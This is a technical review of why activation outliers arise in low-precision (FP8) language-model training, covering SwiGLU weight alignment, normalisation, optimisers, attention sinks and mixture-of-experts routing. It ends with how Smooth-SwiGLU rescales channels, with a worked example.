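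They add that the result also covers other gated activation functions, because the proof uses no special property of Swish, zσ(z). This is true of variants whose gate keeps growing with its input, such as those built on ReLU or GELU, but not of the original gated linear unit, whose gate is σ(x·w₂) alone. In that case, the equation for w₂ contains only the σ′ term and the penalty, so w₂ would have to be zero.

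### The last step needs another assumption

The equation w₁ = A²w₁ does not make w₁ an eigenvector of A. It allows w₁ to be a mixture of eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 and eigenvectors with eigenvalue −1. Suppose Au = u and Av = −v. Then

w₁ = u + v and w₂ = u − v

also solve both equations, since A(u − v) = u + v and A(u + v) = u − v. Because A is symmetric, u and v are perpendicular, so w₁ and w₂ have the same length. The theorem's assumptions do guarantee equal lengths. The angle between the vectors is a different matter:

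cos θ = (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²) / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)

If u and v are equally long, w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, the opposite of alignment.

A channel with perpendicular weight vectors can produce large outputs of both signs. For example, if w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1), the inputs (t, 0) and (0, −t) with t large both open the gate, and the channel outputs t² for the first and −t² for the second. Both stationary-point equations hold if δ is −μ/t² for the first input and +μ/t² for the second. With squared-error losses, and targets that are strongly positive for the first input and strongly negative for the second, a perpendicular pair like this is even a true minimum. An aligned channel could not do this, because all its large outputs have the same sign.

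In general, when the gate is open, the output equals (x·u)² − (x·v)². Alignment means that one of the two squares has disappeared.

The conclusion holds if all the δₙ have the same sign. If none is positive, every λₙ is at least zero, A has no negative eigenvalues, and w₁ = w₂. If none is negative, w₁ = −w₂. But this is a strong requirement, because taking the dot product of the first stationary-point equation with w₁ gives Σₙ δₙaₙ = −μ‖w₁‖², which is close to zero when the penalty is weak. For a channel whose outputs are mostly positive, the δₙ must then either nearly cancel or all be tiny. Cancellation seems more likely in a model that cannot fit its training data perfectly, the case Fishman and colleagues have in mind, so the δₙ would have mixed signs.

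The weaker condition that A does not have both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues is enough. The proof does not settle whether this is typical of trained language models, which is an empirical question.

The same algebra does suggest why alignment might happen during training, before any stationary point. Under plain gradient descent with an open gate, u changes at a rate proportional to (A − I)u, and v at a rate proportional to −(A + I)v, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty shrinks both, but u still grows along directions where A has eigenvalues above 1, while v shrinks as long as A has no eigenvalue below −1. The weights then become both longer and more parallel. This is only a sketch, since A changes as the model learns, but it doesn't depend on the flawed step.

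### From the theorem to real training

Language-model training departs from the theorem in two more ways, because developers usually train with AdamW. This optimiser divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, and it applies weight decay, its counterpart of the ℓ2 penalty, directly to the weights instead of adding it to the gradient. At a point where AdamW stopped moving, the weights would roughly satisfy w₁ = D₁Bw₂ and w₂ = D₂Bw₁, where B is a symmetric matrix that resembles A, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the different rescalings for w₁ and w₂. D₁B and D₂B are generally neither symmetric nor equal, so exact alignment no longer follows even when every δₙ has the same sign.

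Real training runs also do not reach a point where the weights stop changing. Fishman and colleagues planned to train on 2 trillion tokens, and the alignment they observed happened between about 6% and 10% of the way through, while the model was still learning quickly.

The assumption about the gate has better support. In one batch taken after 200 billion tokens of training, |x·w₂| exceeded 1 for about 99% of tokens in an outlier channel. That threshold is too low to be strong evidence, because σ′(1) is 0.197, not far below its maximum of 0.25. But |x·w₂| also exceeded e, or 2.72, for about 96.5% of tokens, and σ′ is at most 0.058 there. For a token with a projection of exactly 2.72, the term that the theorem drops is still 17% as large as the one it keeps, but at 5 it is only about 3%. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation for most tokens in that channel. However, the vectors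 had already been aligning for tens of billions of tokens by then, so the batch can't show that the gate saturated before they began to align.

The September 2024 version of the paper attributed the gate's move into this regime to growing inputs, while the later version attributes it to a growing w₂. The later explanation is more convincing because RMSNorm fixes the length of the input, which in Llama 2 7B is √4,096 = 64, apart from the learned gains. With weight vectors of length 1, the largest possible output is therefore about 64 for a ReLU or GELU channel and 4,096 for an aligned SwiGLU channel. Outputs can exceed these limits only if the weights or gains grow.

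### The Llama 2 7B run

The main evidence comes from Fishman and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 7B in both BF16 and FP8. They used the original model's hyperparameters, 256 Gaudi2 processors and RedPajama, an open collection of web pages, books and code. The FP8 run used E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 in the backward pass, with delayed scaling. Its loss followed the BF16 loss until somewhere between 200 and 220 billion tokens and then diverged sharply.

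In one channel that produced outliers, the entries of w₁ and w₂ were almost uncorrelated after 8 billion training tokens. Their correlation rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while the norms of both vectors increased. By 330 billion tokens, the entries were highly correlated. Another outlier channel developed a strong negative correlation instead, which fits the w₁ = −w₂ case.

The timing fits the theory well, but it doesn't show that alignment caused the divergence. The paper's plots follow individual channels that were already known to produce outliers, and it is unclear from the correlation figure whether its weights come from the FP8 or BF16 run. If they come from the FP8 run, arithmetic errors could have contributed to the growth.

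w₁ and w₂ can become aligned without FP8 training. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied the residual-stream channels that carry the largest values in the released Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained in BF16. The feed-forward layers that write these values have a few hidden channels with unusually large output weights, and in those hidden channels w₁ and w₂ are highly collinear.

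Sun and colleagues also found that the gate passes the affected tokens' projections through almost unchanged. The residual channel then receives approximately λ(x·s)², where s is a fixed direction and λ a large constant, which is the squaring that the theory describes. All the affected residual channels share nearly the same s, so they spike together. Only a few layers are involved. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward layer of the second block creates the spikes, and that of the 31st block cancels them.

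Unlike the sporadic spikes in the FP8 run, these occur on almost every first token of a sequence. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the tokens in the vocabulary trigger them when placed first. Since every training batch contains first tokens, a record of past maxima would normally include values of about that size, so delayed scaling should handle these spikes better than an outlier that appears once in many steps.

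### Restoring BF16 in one layer

The stronger causal evidence comes from an ablation in which Fishman and colleagues repeated the FP8 run with the w₃ layer in BF16 and every other linear layer still in FP8. The run didn't diverge, and its loss followed the BF16 baseline for the full 2 trillion tokens. On four standard benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Winogrande, the finished model's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the baseline's.

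The fatal error therefore arose in the w₃ layer. The normalisation and attention layers did not cause the divergence on their own, since the model trained successfully with FP8 in all the other linear layers. The result also motivated Smooth-SwiGLU, which lets w₃ run in FP8 again.

The "SwiGLU output in BF16" ablation keeps the w₃ layer's weights and incoming gradients out of FP8, as well as its activations, so it can't show which of the three caused the failure. The activations are the most likely cause, given how large they had become. The ablation also can't show where the outliers came from, because the w₃ layer would fail in the same way if something other than weight alignment had produced them.

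The run also used delayed scaling. Fishman and colleagues dismissed dynamic scaling as often impractical and did not test it as a remedy. E4M3 tolerates outliers of several hundred when the scaling factor is current, so the same aligned channels might have been harmless with dynamic scaling. The divergence is good evidence that SwiGLU outliers can break FP8 training when the factors are out of date, but much weaker evidence about training with dynamic or block scaling.

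### How many channels align

Most SwiGLU channels in trained models are not aligned, although the theorem might seem to imply that all of them would be after enough training. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the weight vectors of the hidden channels in 12 trained models, including Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose results they report in detail and describe as representative, the cosine between w₁ and w₂ is close to zero for the vast majority of channels, but almost every layer has some exceptions.

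They explain the majority by arguing that two perpendicular vectors make a more selective detector. If w₁ and w₂ coincide, the channel responds to half of all possible inputs. If they are perpendicular, it gives a positive output only when the input has a positive dot product with both, which happens for a quarter of inputs. This effect, which they call double checking, favors keeping the vectors apart during training. The alignment theorem leaves it out because it treats the per-sample derivatives as given.

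The ℓ2 penalty may not explain every aligned channel, since some appear to serve a recognisable function. One channel in the last layer of OLMo-7B, whose two vectors have a cosine of −0.72, removes the prediction "again" from the residual stream in some contexts. Gerstner and Schütze interpret many such channels in the final layers as suppressing predictions that are no longer needed. Alignment in a trained model is therefore weak evidence for the theorem by itself. The growth curves in the Llama 2 7B run are better evidence, because they show a channel becoming aligned as its weights grow.

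For FP8, however, a few aligned channels are enough, because they can cause saturation on many tokens.

### What the GELU control shows

If SwiGLU's quadratic growth causes FP8 training to diverge, a model whose activation function grows linearly should train stably. Fishman and colleagues tested this by training a 125-million-parameter GPT-3-style model with GELU on C4, a collection of web text. Its FP8 loss followed the BF16 loss for about 300 billion tokens, well past the point at which Llama 2 7B diverged.

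This is a weak control. The model is 56 times smaller than Llama 2 7B and differs from it in architecture and training data, and there was no SwiGLU model of the same size to compare it with. A 125-million-parameter SwiGLU model might have trained just as smoothly. A convincing test would be to train two 7-billion-parameter models in FP8, identical except for the activation function, to well beyond 220 billion tokens.

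Sun and colleagues used a model closer in size, but they did not test FP8. They trained a Llama-style 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the run with one change at a time and recorded the largest value in the residual stream.

| Change from the baseline | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU, weight decay 0.1, 100 billion tokens) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
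| GELU instead of SwiGLU | 3,369 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| 200 billion tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |

The GELU result doesn't necessarily contradict Fishman and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation fell by only 12%, but they measured the residual stream after the w₃ layer, where a GELU channel with a moderate output can still write a huge value through large output weights. RMSNorm shrinks that value before the next layer converts it to FP8. The FP8 run failed at the input to w₃, where GELU's linear growth should help. So the result shows that GELU doesn't prevent large values in the residual stream, but it doesn't show whether GELU prevents the ones that harm the w₃ layer.

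The weight-decay result is harder to explain with the theorem. Without weight decay, μ is zero and the argument for alignment no longer applies, yet the largest activation more than tripled. Fishman and colleagues expect weak regularisation to make outliers worse because it lets the weights grow longer, and at zero this growth is the only explanation left. This suggests that the length of the weights may matter as much as their alignment, though Sun and colleagues did not report the angle between w₁ and w₂ in this run.

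Outliers don't have to increase with every extra token. The largest activation in the 200-billion-token run was about half that of the 100-billion-token run, though these were separate runs rather than one model followed over time, and the measurement was again taken in the residual stream. Hernández-Cano and colleagues have also questioned whether quadratic growth is a complete explanation, after they trained a model with a quadratic activation function and its outliers stayed small.

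### Why earlier FP8 studies missed the effect

Before this work, the longest published FP8 language-model runs had ended at about 100 billion tokens. *FP8-LM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study, trained models of 125 million, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and one of 175 billion parameters on 40 billion. The loss curves of the three largest nearly matched those of BF16. In the Llama 2 7B run, the correlation between w₁ and w₂ didn't start to rise steeply until 125 billion tokens, and the loss diverged at 200 billion or later, so the problem would not have been visible if that run had also stopped at 100 billion.

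Run length may not be the only reason. Peng and colleagues describe their models as GPT-style with two changes, rotary position embeddings and a faster attention algorithm, and don't mention SwiGLU. If the models used GELU, as GPT-3 did, they had no pair of weight vectors that could align, and a longer run might also have stayed stable.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of how far alignment has progressed, because weights change once per training step, not once per token. In Peng and colleagues' study, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 million tokens per step and finished after about 25,000 steps, while the 125-million-parameter model trained on 1 million per step and took about 100,000. The 200-billion-token figure therefore applies to one model, batch size and learning-rate schedule. A team with larger batches or a different schedule could see the same instability earlier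 or later, and would learn more from tracking the correlation and length of w₁ and w₂ than from counting tokens.

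## What else makes outliers grow?

Weight alignment requires a gated activation function, but networks without one also develop large outliers. Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models, which use GELU, and recorded activations as large as 32,889. Researchers have also proposed normalisation, the optimiser, the structure of the weight matrices, attention, and model size as causes.

Much of the evidence comes from the residual stream, which limits its relevance to FP8. RMSNorm shrinks large values to a size that E4M3 handles easily before they reach the FP8 layers. An outlier in the stream therefore does little harm to those layers unless the learned gains enlarge it or the software converts the stream itself to FP8.

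### Normalisation

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested an earlier suspicion that the learned gains and offsets of normalisation layers create outliers. They trained 130-million-parameter models with RMSNorm, with LayerNorm (which also subtracts the mean), and with RMSNorm without learned parameters. Kurtosis rose steeply in all three and was highest in the last. Outliers also appeared when the normalisation came after each layer instead of before it.

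They then removed the normalisation before the attention and feed-forward layers. To keep training stable, they shrank each layer's contribution to the residual stream and normalised the queries and keys. At 1.2 billion parameters, this model and the standard one both reached a perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion parameters, after 6 billion tokens, average kurtosis had exceeded 600 in the standard model but stayed below 10 in the modified one.

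That is strong evidence that the standard block promotes outliers and that a model can work without them. The evidence against normalisation itself is weaker, because the modified block differs from the standard one in several ways, and shrinking the layers' contributions reduced outliers even in a model that kept its normalisation.

The proposed explanation is that the vectors of different tokens become too similar as they pass through the network. He and colleagues compute kurtosis from the root mean square of each channel across tokens. If every token's vector has the same length, their argument reduces to

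kurtosis + C = d × mean(cos²)

where d is the number of channels, the mean runs over all pairs of tokens, and C, which is never negative, measures how strongly different channels vary together. If the token vectors are nearly parallel, the right-hand side approaches d, which is also the largest possible kurtosis. In the second layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 at about the same time as the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8.

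The equation limits how high kurtosis can go but does not force it to rise. If every token had the same vector of 1s and −1s, the tokens would be perfectly similar and the kurtosis would still be 1, with C making up the rest. He and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is "not fully rigorous" for this reason. Outliers could also cause the similarity, since one huge value in the same channel of every token makes all the vectors nearly parallel.

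Learned gains can still matter in particular models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes failures in Google's Gemma-3, where activations exceeded the 65,536 limit of FP16, a 16-bit format with a much narrower range than BF16. Investigators traced the problem to successive normalisation layers, the last of which produced overly large values.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues challenged the SwiGLU explanation with a quadratic model that had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 420 billion tokens. Its activation function, xIELU, grows quadratically with a single projection, so it behaves like a SwiGLU channel whose weight vectors are aligned from the start. The model's kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a Llama-style model, and the kurtosis of its queries, keys and values grew at a sub-linear to logarithmic rate. If quadratic growth were enough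 to cause large outliers, the model should have had them throughout training.

The model also normalised its queries, its keys and each layer's output, but not each layer's input. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable architecture can control quadratic growth, but it doesn't show that quadratic growth is harmless in Llama. The Llama-style comparison model ran for only 100 billion tokens, but it already had far higher kurtosis. In the Llama 2 7B run, weight alignment became pronounced only after 125 billion tokens, so something other than alignment probably produced these early outliers.

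### The optimiser and the learning rate

AdamW scales the update to each weight separately, which may allow a few channels to grow much faster than the rest. He et al. tested this with SOAP, an optimiser that rotates the weights into a basis computed from their gradients, applies AdamW there, and rotates the result back. They trained a 125-million-parameter OPT model, which has no gated activation function, on about 12 billion tokens and then converted it to INT8.

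| Training setup | Kurtosis | Perplexity in 16/32-bit | Perplexity in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, learning rate 0.0004 | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001, larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| SOAP, learning rate 0.001 | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.4 |

A larger ε makes AdamW less adaptive because it limits how much the optimiser enlarges the updates of weights with small gradients. SOAP cut kurtosis twelvefold compared with AdamW at the same learning rate and ε, and almost removed the damage from INT8 conversion. But kurtosis predicted that damage poorly among the AdamW runs, where the run with the lowest kurtosis had the worst INT8 perplexity. The AdamW results in INT8 also varied widely when the researchers repeated the conversion.

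In other experiments, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing convergence. A larger ε also reduced them in a 7-billion-parameter model, but the model learned much more slowly.

Outliers can also surge when the learning rate falls. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a model without normalisation on its layer outputs, with both attention and the linear layers in FP8. It was stable until the learning rate began to fall, at about 42 billion tokens. The kurtosis of the queries, keys and values then increased, most of all in the later layers, and the loss diverged. They suggest that the change in learning rate altered the model's statistics and that these changes accumulated in the residual stream. Their 420-billion-token run had no learning-rate decay, so it does not test this risk, but their shorter runs with the same architecture went through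 decay without diverging.

FP8 itself can contribute to outliers. In an earlier version of that model, the learned gains that rescale the normalised queries and keys grew explosively in low precision. An ℓ2 penalty on the gains delayed the divergence, and fixing them at a constant made training much more stable.

### Singular vectors

Liang and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation, which starts from a feed-forward layer without its activation function, y = BAx. The matrix A projects the input x up to the hidden channels, and B projects the result back down. Singular value decomposition writes A as a sum of simple pieces. Piece i measures how far the input points along a direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by a number sᵢ, and writes it out along a direction uᵢ. If w is the row of B that produces output channel k, then

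yₖ = Σᵢ sᵢ (w·uᵢ)(vᵢ·x)

The output is huge when all three factors in one term are large, which happens when the input points along vᵢ and w points along the matching uᵢ.

The main example is the first feed-forward layer with an extreme outlier in ViT-B, a vision transformer. The leading term alone gives a predicted output of about 938, the product of s₁ = 18.189, w·u₁ = −9.185 and v₁·x = −5.617. Adding GELU reduced the prediction to about 884, and the measured output was 880.

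The equation holds for any pair of matrices, so the important result is that a single term accounts for almost the whole outlier. The value of 9.185 for w·u₁ does not prove that the two vectors are closely aligned, because a long w would also produce a large value. The input alignment is moderate. After normalisation, an input to ViT-B has a length of about 28, ignoring learned gains and offsets, so a projection of 5.617 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.2. The projection is still more than five times the typical value for a random direction.

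Liang and colleagues report that the formula almost always predicted extreme outliers accurately when they occurred. It also predicted some that did not occur, because it leaves out the activation function. More importantly, it describes how trained weights produce an outlier but does not explain why training produces such weights.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mechanism in language models, described in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They found that a single channel in the input to one feed-forward layer, at a fixed position in each model, controls whether a token develops huge residual-stream values. Once that channel's value is extreme enough, the layer's output approaches a quadratic combination of a few columns of the output matrix. These columns already have the shape of the outlier, so the weights determine which channels it appears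 in.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the data cause outliers. The real text that produced extreme outliers in the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B produced only values below 10 in an untrained copy. The outliers persisted when they gave the trained model Gaussian noise instead. They concluded that extreme outliers are an artefact of training and do not depend on the data.

The test shows only that a trained network doesn't need meaningful input to produce outliers, so the immediate cause lies in its weights. But the model learned those weights from text, and the test cannot show whether training on different data would have produced the same structure. To find out, researchers would have to train models on data without the suspected features, such as very frequent tokens.

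Tests with noise inputs also cannot rule out that the outliers depend on a token's position. A network like Llama 2 7B, which produces spikes on almost any first token, could also produce them on the first token of a noise input.

### Attention heads that have nothing to add

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, linked outliers to the uneven frequency of words in text. They found no outliers in transformers trained on proteins or audio, which they attribute to those models' much smaller vocabularies. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the outliers they found in a vision transformer, which has no vocabulary.

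*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) proposes the "no-op" hypothesis, an explanation that covers both text and images. Sometimes an attention head has nothing useful to add to a token, but it cannot switch off because its attention weights must sum to one. It can instead put nearly all its weight on a token with little information, such as a full stop, whose value vector the model has learned to keep small. The head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

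To put nearly all its weight on one token, an attention head needs a large gap between that token's score and the others. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, never gives a weight of exactly zero. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens where all the other scores are equal, the chosen token's score must be 12.9 higher to leave only 1% of the weight for the rest, and 15.2 higher to leave 0.1%. Normalisation shrinks large values before attention, so the preceding feed-forward layer has to produce an even larger value to create the gap. Because the weights never reach zero, there is always some pressure during training to widen the gap, so Bondarenko and colleagues expect outliers to increase with longer training.

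The pattern of outliers fits the attention hypothesis. In BERT-base, an older language model, more than 97% of the outliers in two late layers occurred at delimiters, such as full stops, commas and the token that separates passages. In a vision transformer, they appeared mostly on uninformative image patches, such as the background. Outliers in images are therefore consistent with the attention explanation, but they count against one based on word frequency.

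The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Bondarenko and colleagues stretched the range of the attention weights and then clipped it, so that weights could be exactly zero, exactly one, or either, depending on the settings. They trained BERT-base with several settings and converted the trained models to INT8.

| Weights the head can clip | Largest activation | Perplexity in 16-bit | Perplexity in INT8 |
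|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard softmax) | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| Weights above about 0.97 become one | 741 | 4.49 | 1,469 |
| Weights below about 0.003 become zero | 688 | 4.46 | 636 |
| Weights below about 0.03 become zero | 20 | 4.41 | 4.55 |

The last two rows probably differ because of the size of the threshold. The training sequences held up to 128 tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly over a full sequence would give each token a weight of about 0.008. A threshold of 0.03 sets all of these weights to zero, so the head adds nothing and does not need a large score. With a threshold of 0.003 the weights stay above zero, and the head still needs a token to absorb its attention. The experiment shows that the need for near-zero attention output caused most of the outliers in this 109-million-parameter model, but it does not test long FP8 runs.

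*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a related pattern in larger models. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, at most four of about 40,000 values in a short text were huge. They always occurred in the same two channels, on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while ordinary values had a median magnitude of about 0.2.

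When the researchers set these values to zero in one layer, the model's perplexity became infinite. Setting them to their average left perplexity at 5.47 on one test dataset and barely changed it on two others. The values therefore work like constants that the model has stored on convenient tokens, and later layers direct most of their attention to those tokens. When Sun, Chen and colleagues added learnable constants to attention as an extra key and value, newly trained models no longer developed the huge activations.

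Liang and colleagues tested a similar change and found a smaller effect. The largest activation fell from 823 to 163 in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and from 1,556 to 478 in Swin-T, a small vision transformer. Attention may therefore explain many, but not all, of the largest outliers.

The attention account explains why outliers exist better than it explains why an FP8 run might fail after 200 billion tokens, because delayed scaling can set a suitable scale in advance for values that hardly change. There is also little evidence that outliers grow steadily. Puccetti and colleagues cite earlier work in which outliers had already emerged in a BERT model after 50,000 training steps, and say that the outliers' effect varied inconsistently across later checkpoints.

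### Longer runs and larger models

Warnings that outliers get worse "at scale" can refer to longer training or larger models, and experiments often change both. In *µnit Scaling*, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary FP8 models with 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The three smaller models matched their BF16 counterparts, while the largest had frequent loss spikes and failed to converge properly. But the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, compared with 140 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the failure could have come from its size, its longer run, or both.

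Outliers can shrink within a single run. He and colleagues found that kurtosis in standard models could rise and then fall. In Liang and colleagues' ViT-B run, the largest activation reached 1,579 during training but had fallen to 106 by the end.

Some evidence suggests that larger models have larger outliers. In GPT-2 models with 124 million, 350 million, 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues recorded peaks of 823, 24,563, 32,361 and 32,889. Most of the increase came between the two smallest models. In the Swin family of vision transformers, the peak rose from 1,556 to 6,402 between the small and medium sizes, then fell to 4,824 in the largest.

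Hernández-Cano and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend. When they ran attention in FP8 as well as the linear layers, larger models diverged later. Converting their token counts into training steps, using the batch sizes they list, makes the trend less clear.

| Architecture | Parameters | Tokens before divergence | Approximate steps | Planned peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
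| Llama 3 | 390 million | 0.7 billion | 1,300 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 | 1.5 billion | 1.1 billion | 1,000 | 0.00025 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 6.6 billion | 3,100 | 0.00015 |
| OLMo 2 | 390 million | 3.3 billion | 6,300 | 0.001 |
| OLMo 2 | 1.5 billion | 15.9 billion | 15,200 | 0.00025 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter Llama model trained on more tokens than the smallest one before failing, but not for more steps. The larger models also had lower learning rates, which He and colleagues say reduce outliers. The two smaller Llama models failed while their learning rates were still rising towards the planned peak.

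These results are consistent with larger models having larger outliers, because the time to divergence doesn't measure outlier size. With attention in FP8, a run can fail because of errors in queries and keys long before slow changes in the feed-forward layers matter. A larger model could therefore have larger outliers and still fail later. Hernández-Cano and colleagues leave the cause of the trend open, and their table is weak evidence that size itself protects a model.

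Mixture-of-experts models add another possible cause, the routing of tokens to experts. DeepSeek (2026) reports that loss spikes in its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, consistently coincided with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. DeepSeek found that routing appeared to make the outliers worse, and that training became more stable when experts were chosen using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. One plausible reading is that an outlier changes the routing, which then changes the experts' updates in a way that produces more outliers. Using an older copy would interrupt that loop. DeepSeek also limited the values inside SwiGLU, and it says a full theoretical explanation remains an open question.

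Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides evidence that routing is not always the main cause. In an early run of this 80-billion-parameter model, the loss spiked sharply as the experts' outputs grew rapidly. The engineers tried a penalty on the routing scores and then DeepSeek-V3's method of balancing tokens among experts, but neither stopped the instability.

The engineers also tested the idea that models use outliers to control scale. One huge channel makes RMSNorm shrink all the others. When the engineers gave the model an explicit way to rescale each channel after normalisation, activations became smaller, but outliers remained. The outliers disappeared when the engineers also replaced SwiGLU with the original gated linear unit, whose output grows only linearly, though benchmark scores fell. This suggests that SwiGLU's quadratic growth contributes to outliers, even though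 the model's problems first appeared in its experts. The engineers eventually stabilised training at the original learning rate by adding a penalty on the experts' outputs.

Both companies trained with Muon, an optimiser that transforms whole weight matrices instead of scaling each weight separately. Muon was not enough to prevent outliers, although He and colleagues' results with SOAP might suggest that such an optimiser would prevent them. The two optimisers work differently, and DeepSeek still used AdamW for some parameters, including the normalisation gains.

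Yandex had not seen the instability in smaller models, but it returned when the engineers built a model with fewer layers that kept the full width and the same number of experts per token. This suggests that the instability depends on width or routing rather than depth. It also suggests that testing a model with fewer layers but the full width may reveal outliers before a large run, using less compute.

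## How does Smooth-SwiGLU work, and how well?

Keeping the w₃ layer in BF16 stopped Llama 2 7B from diverging in FP8, but lost some of the speed-up. Fishman and colleagues designed Smooth-SwiGLU to put that layer back into FP8. The method rescales each hidden channel just before conversion, so that an outlier in one channel no longer determines the precision of all the others. It closely resembles SmoothQuant, an earlier method for trained models.

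### SmoothQuant

*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to convert trained language models to INT8. It reports that outliers about 100 times larger than most activations occurred in the same few channels for every token. In a simulation with OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model, giving each channel its own scaling factor kept average accuracy on four benchmarks at 69.4%, compared with 69.5% in FP16. Using one factor per tensor or per token reduced it to about 33%.

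Hardware can't apply per-channel factors efficiently, because a linear layer sums over its input channels:

Yᵥ = Σᵢ Xᵢ Wᵢᵥ

A factor that is the same for a whole token multiplies every term in the sum, so the software can divide it out afterwards. A factor that varies across channels i cannot be taken out of the sum, and applying it inside would interrupt the fast multiplication instructions.

SmoothQuant gets around this by moving the correction into the weights. It divides each activation channel by a factor sᵢ and multiplies the weights for that channel by the same factor:

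Y = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W)

Here diag(s) is a matrix with the factors on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Apart from rounding, the output does not change. Xiao and colleagues choose the factor for channel j from the largest activation and the largest weight in that channel:

sⱼ = max|Xⱼ|^α / max|Wⱼ|^(1−α)

The setting α controls how much of the difficulty moves from the activations into the weights. With α = 1, all activation channels peak at the same value, but the outliers reappear in the weights and accuracy drops sharply. An α of 0.5 worked for all the OPT and BLOOM models, and 0.75 worked for GLM-130B, which has more outliers.

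In an example from the slides of Xiao and colleagues, four channels have activation maxima of 2, 16, 2 and 9, and weight maxima of 2, 1, 2 and 1. With α = 0.5, the smoothing factors are 1, 4, 1 and 3. After smoothing, the channel maxima are 2, 4, 2 and 3 for both activations and weights. The largest activation falls from 16 to 4, while the largest weight rises only from 2 to 4.

The method also works with SwiGLU, although according to the slides this function makes activations harder to quantize. Converting LLaMA 7B to INT8 raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.51 to 11.69, and converting LLaMA 65B raised it from 6.17 to 6.68.

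### Why fixed factors do not suit training

Xiao and colleagues calculate the factors once, from 512 sample sentences, and then build them into the weights. That is reasonable when the weights are fixed. During training, however, a SwiGLU channel may behave normally for 100 billion tokens and then start to spike, so a factor chosen early would be wrong by then.

Permanently rescaling the weights would also change how the network learns, even though it would compute the same function at first. AdamW makes steps of roughly the same size whatever the scale of the gradient, so a weight that SmoothQuant had multiplied by four would change a quarter as fast relative to its size.

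SmoothQuant further relies on outlier channels being large for every token. The spikes that Fishman and colleagues saw in Llama 2 7B were sporadic.

### The Smooth-SwiGLU algorithm

Smooth-SwiGLU recalculates its factors during training and leaves the weights as they are. In each forward pass the software does the following:

1. It computes the SwiGLU output aᵢ for every token and hidden channel.
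2. It splits the resulting tensor by channel and finds the largest magnitude in each channel, working on all channels in parallel.
3. It derives a factor sᵢ for each channel from that maximum.
4. It multiplies each channel by its sᵢ and converts the result to FP8.
5. It multiplies by w₃ and undoes the factor with 1/sᵢ.

In symbols, the w₃ layer receives

sᵢ⁻¹ Q(sᵢ (x·w₁ᵢ)(x·w₂ᵢ) σ(x·w₂ᵢ))

where Q stands for conversion to FP8. Fishman and colleagues also convert x, w₁ and w₂ to FP8 before computing the two projections. They do not spell out how a maximum becomes a factor, but the simplest choice for E4M3 is sᵢ = 448 / max|aᵢ|.

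Smooth-SwiGLU amounts to dynamic scaling with one factor per channel, applied at a single point in the network. Delayed scaling can still be used everywhere else. It can even be used for the smoothed tensor, because if every channel peaks at the same value in every step, the maximum from earlier steps reliably predicts the current one.

Smooth-SwiGLU does not remove the outlier. If a channel produces 30,000, its contribution still enters the residual stream at full size, and w₁ and w₂ can still become more closely aligned. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of 4-bit training, found that this alignment increased steadily throughout training. A method that only rescales the result must therefore handle larger spikes as a run goes on.

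### A worked example

Suppose that channel A peaks at 30,000 and channel B at 10. With one dynamic factor for the whole tensor, the peak in channel A makes values below about 0.065 round to zero, including a value of 0.06 in channel B.

With smoothing, channel B gets a scaling factor of 448 / 10 = 44.8. The same 0.06 becomes 2.69, which rounds to 2.75 in E4M3, and dividing by 44.8 gives 0.061.

| Original value | Channel | After conversion with one shared factor | After conversion with a factor per channel |
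|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | A | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | B | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| 0.06 | B | 0 | 0.061 |
| 0.06 | A | 0 | 0 |

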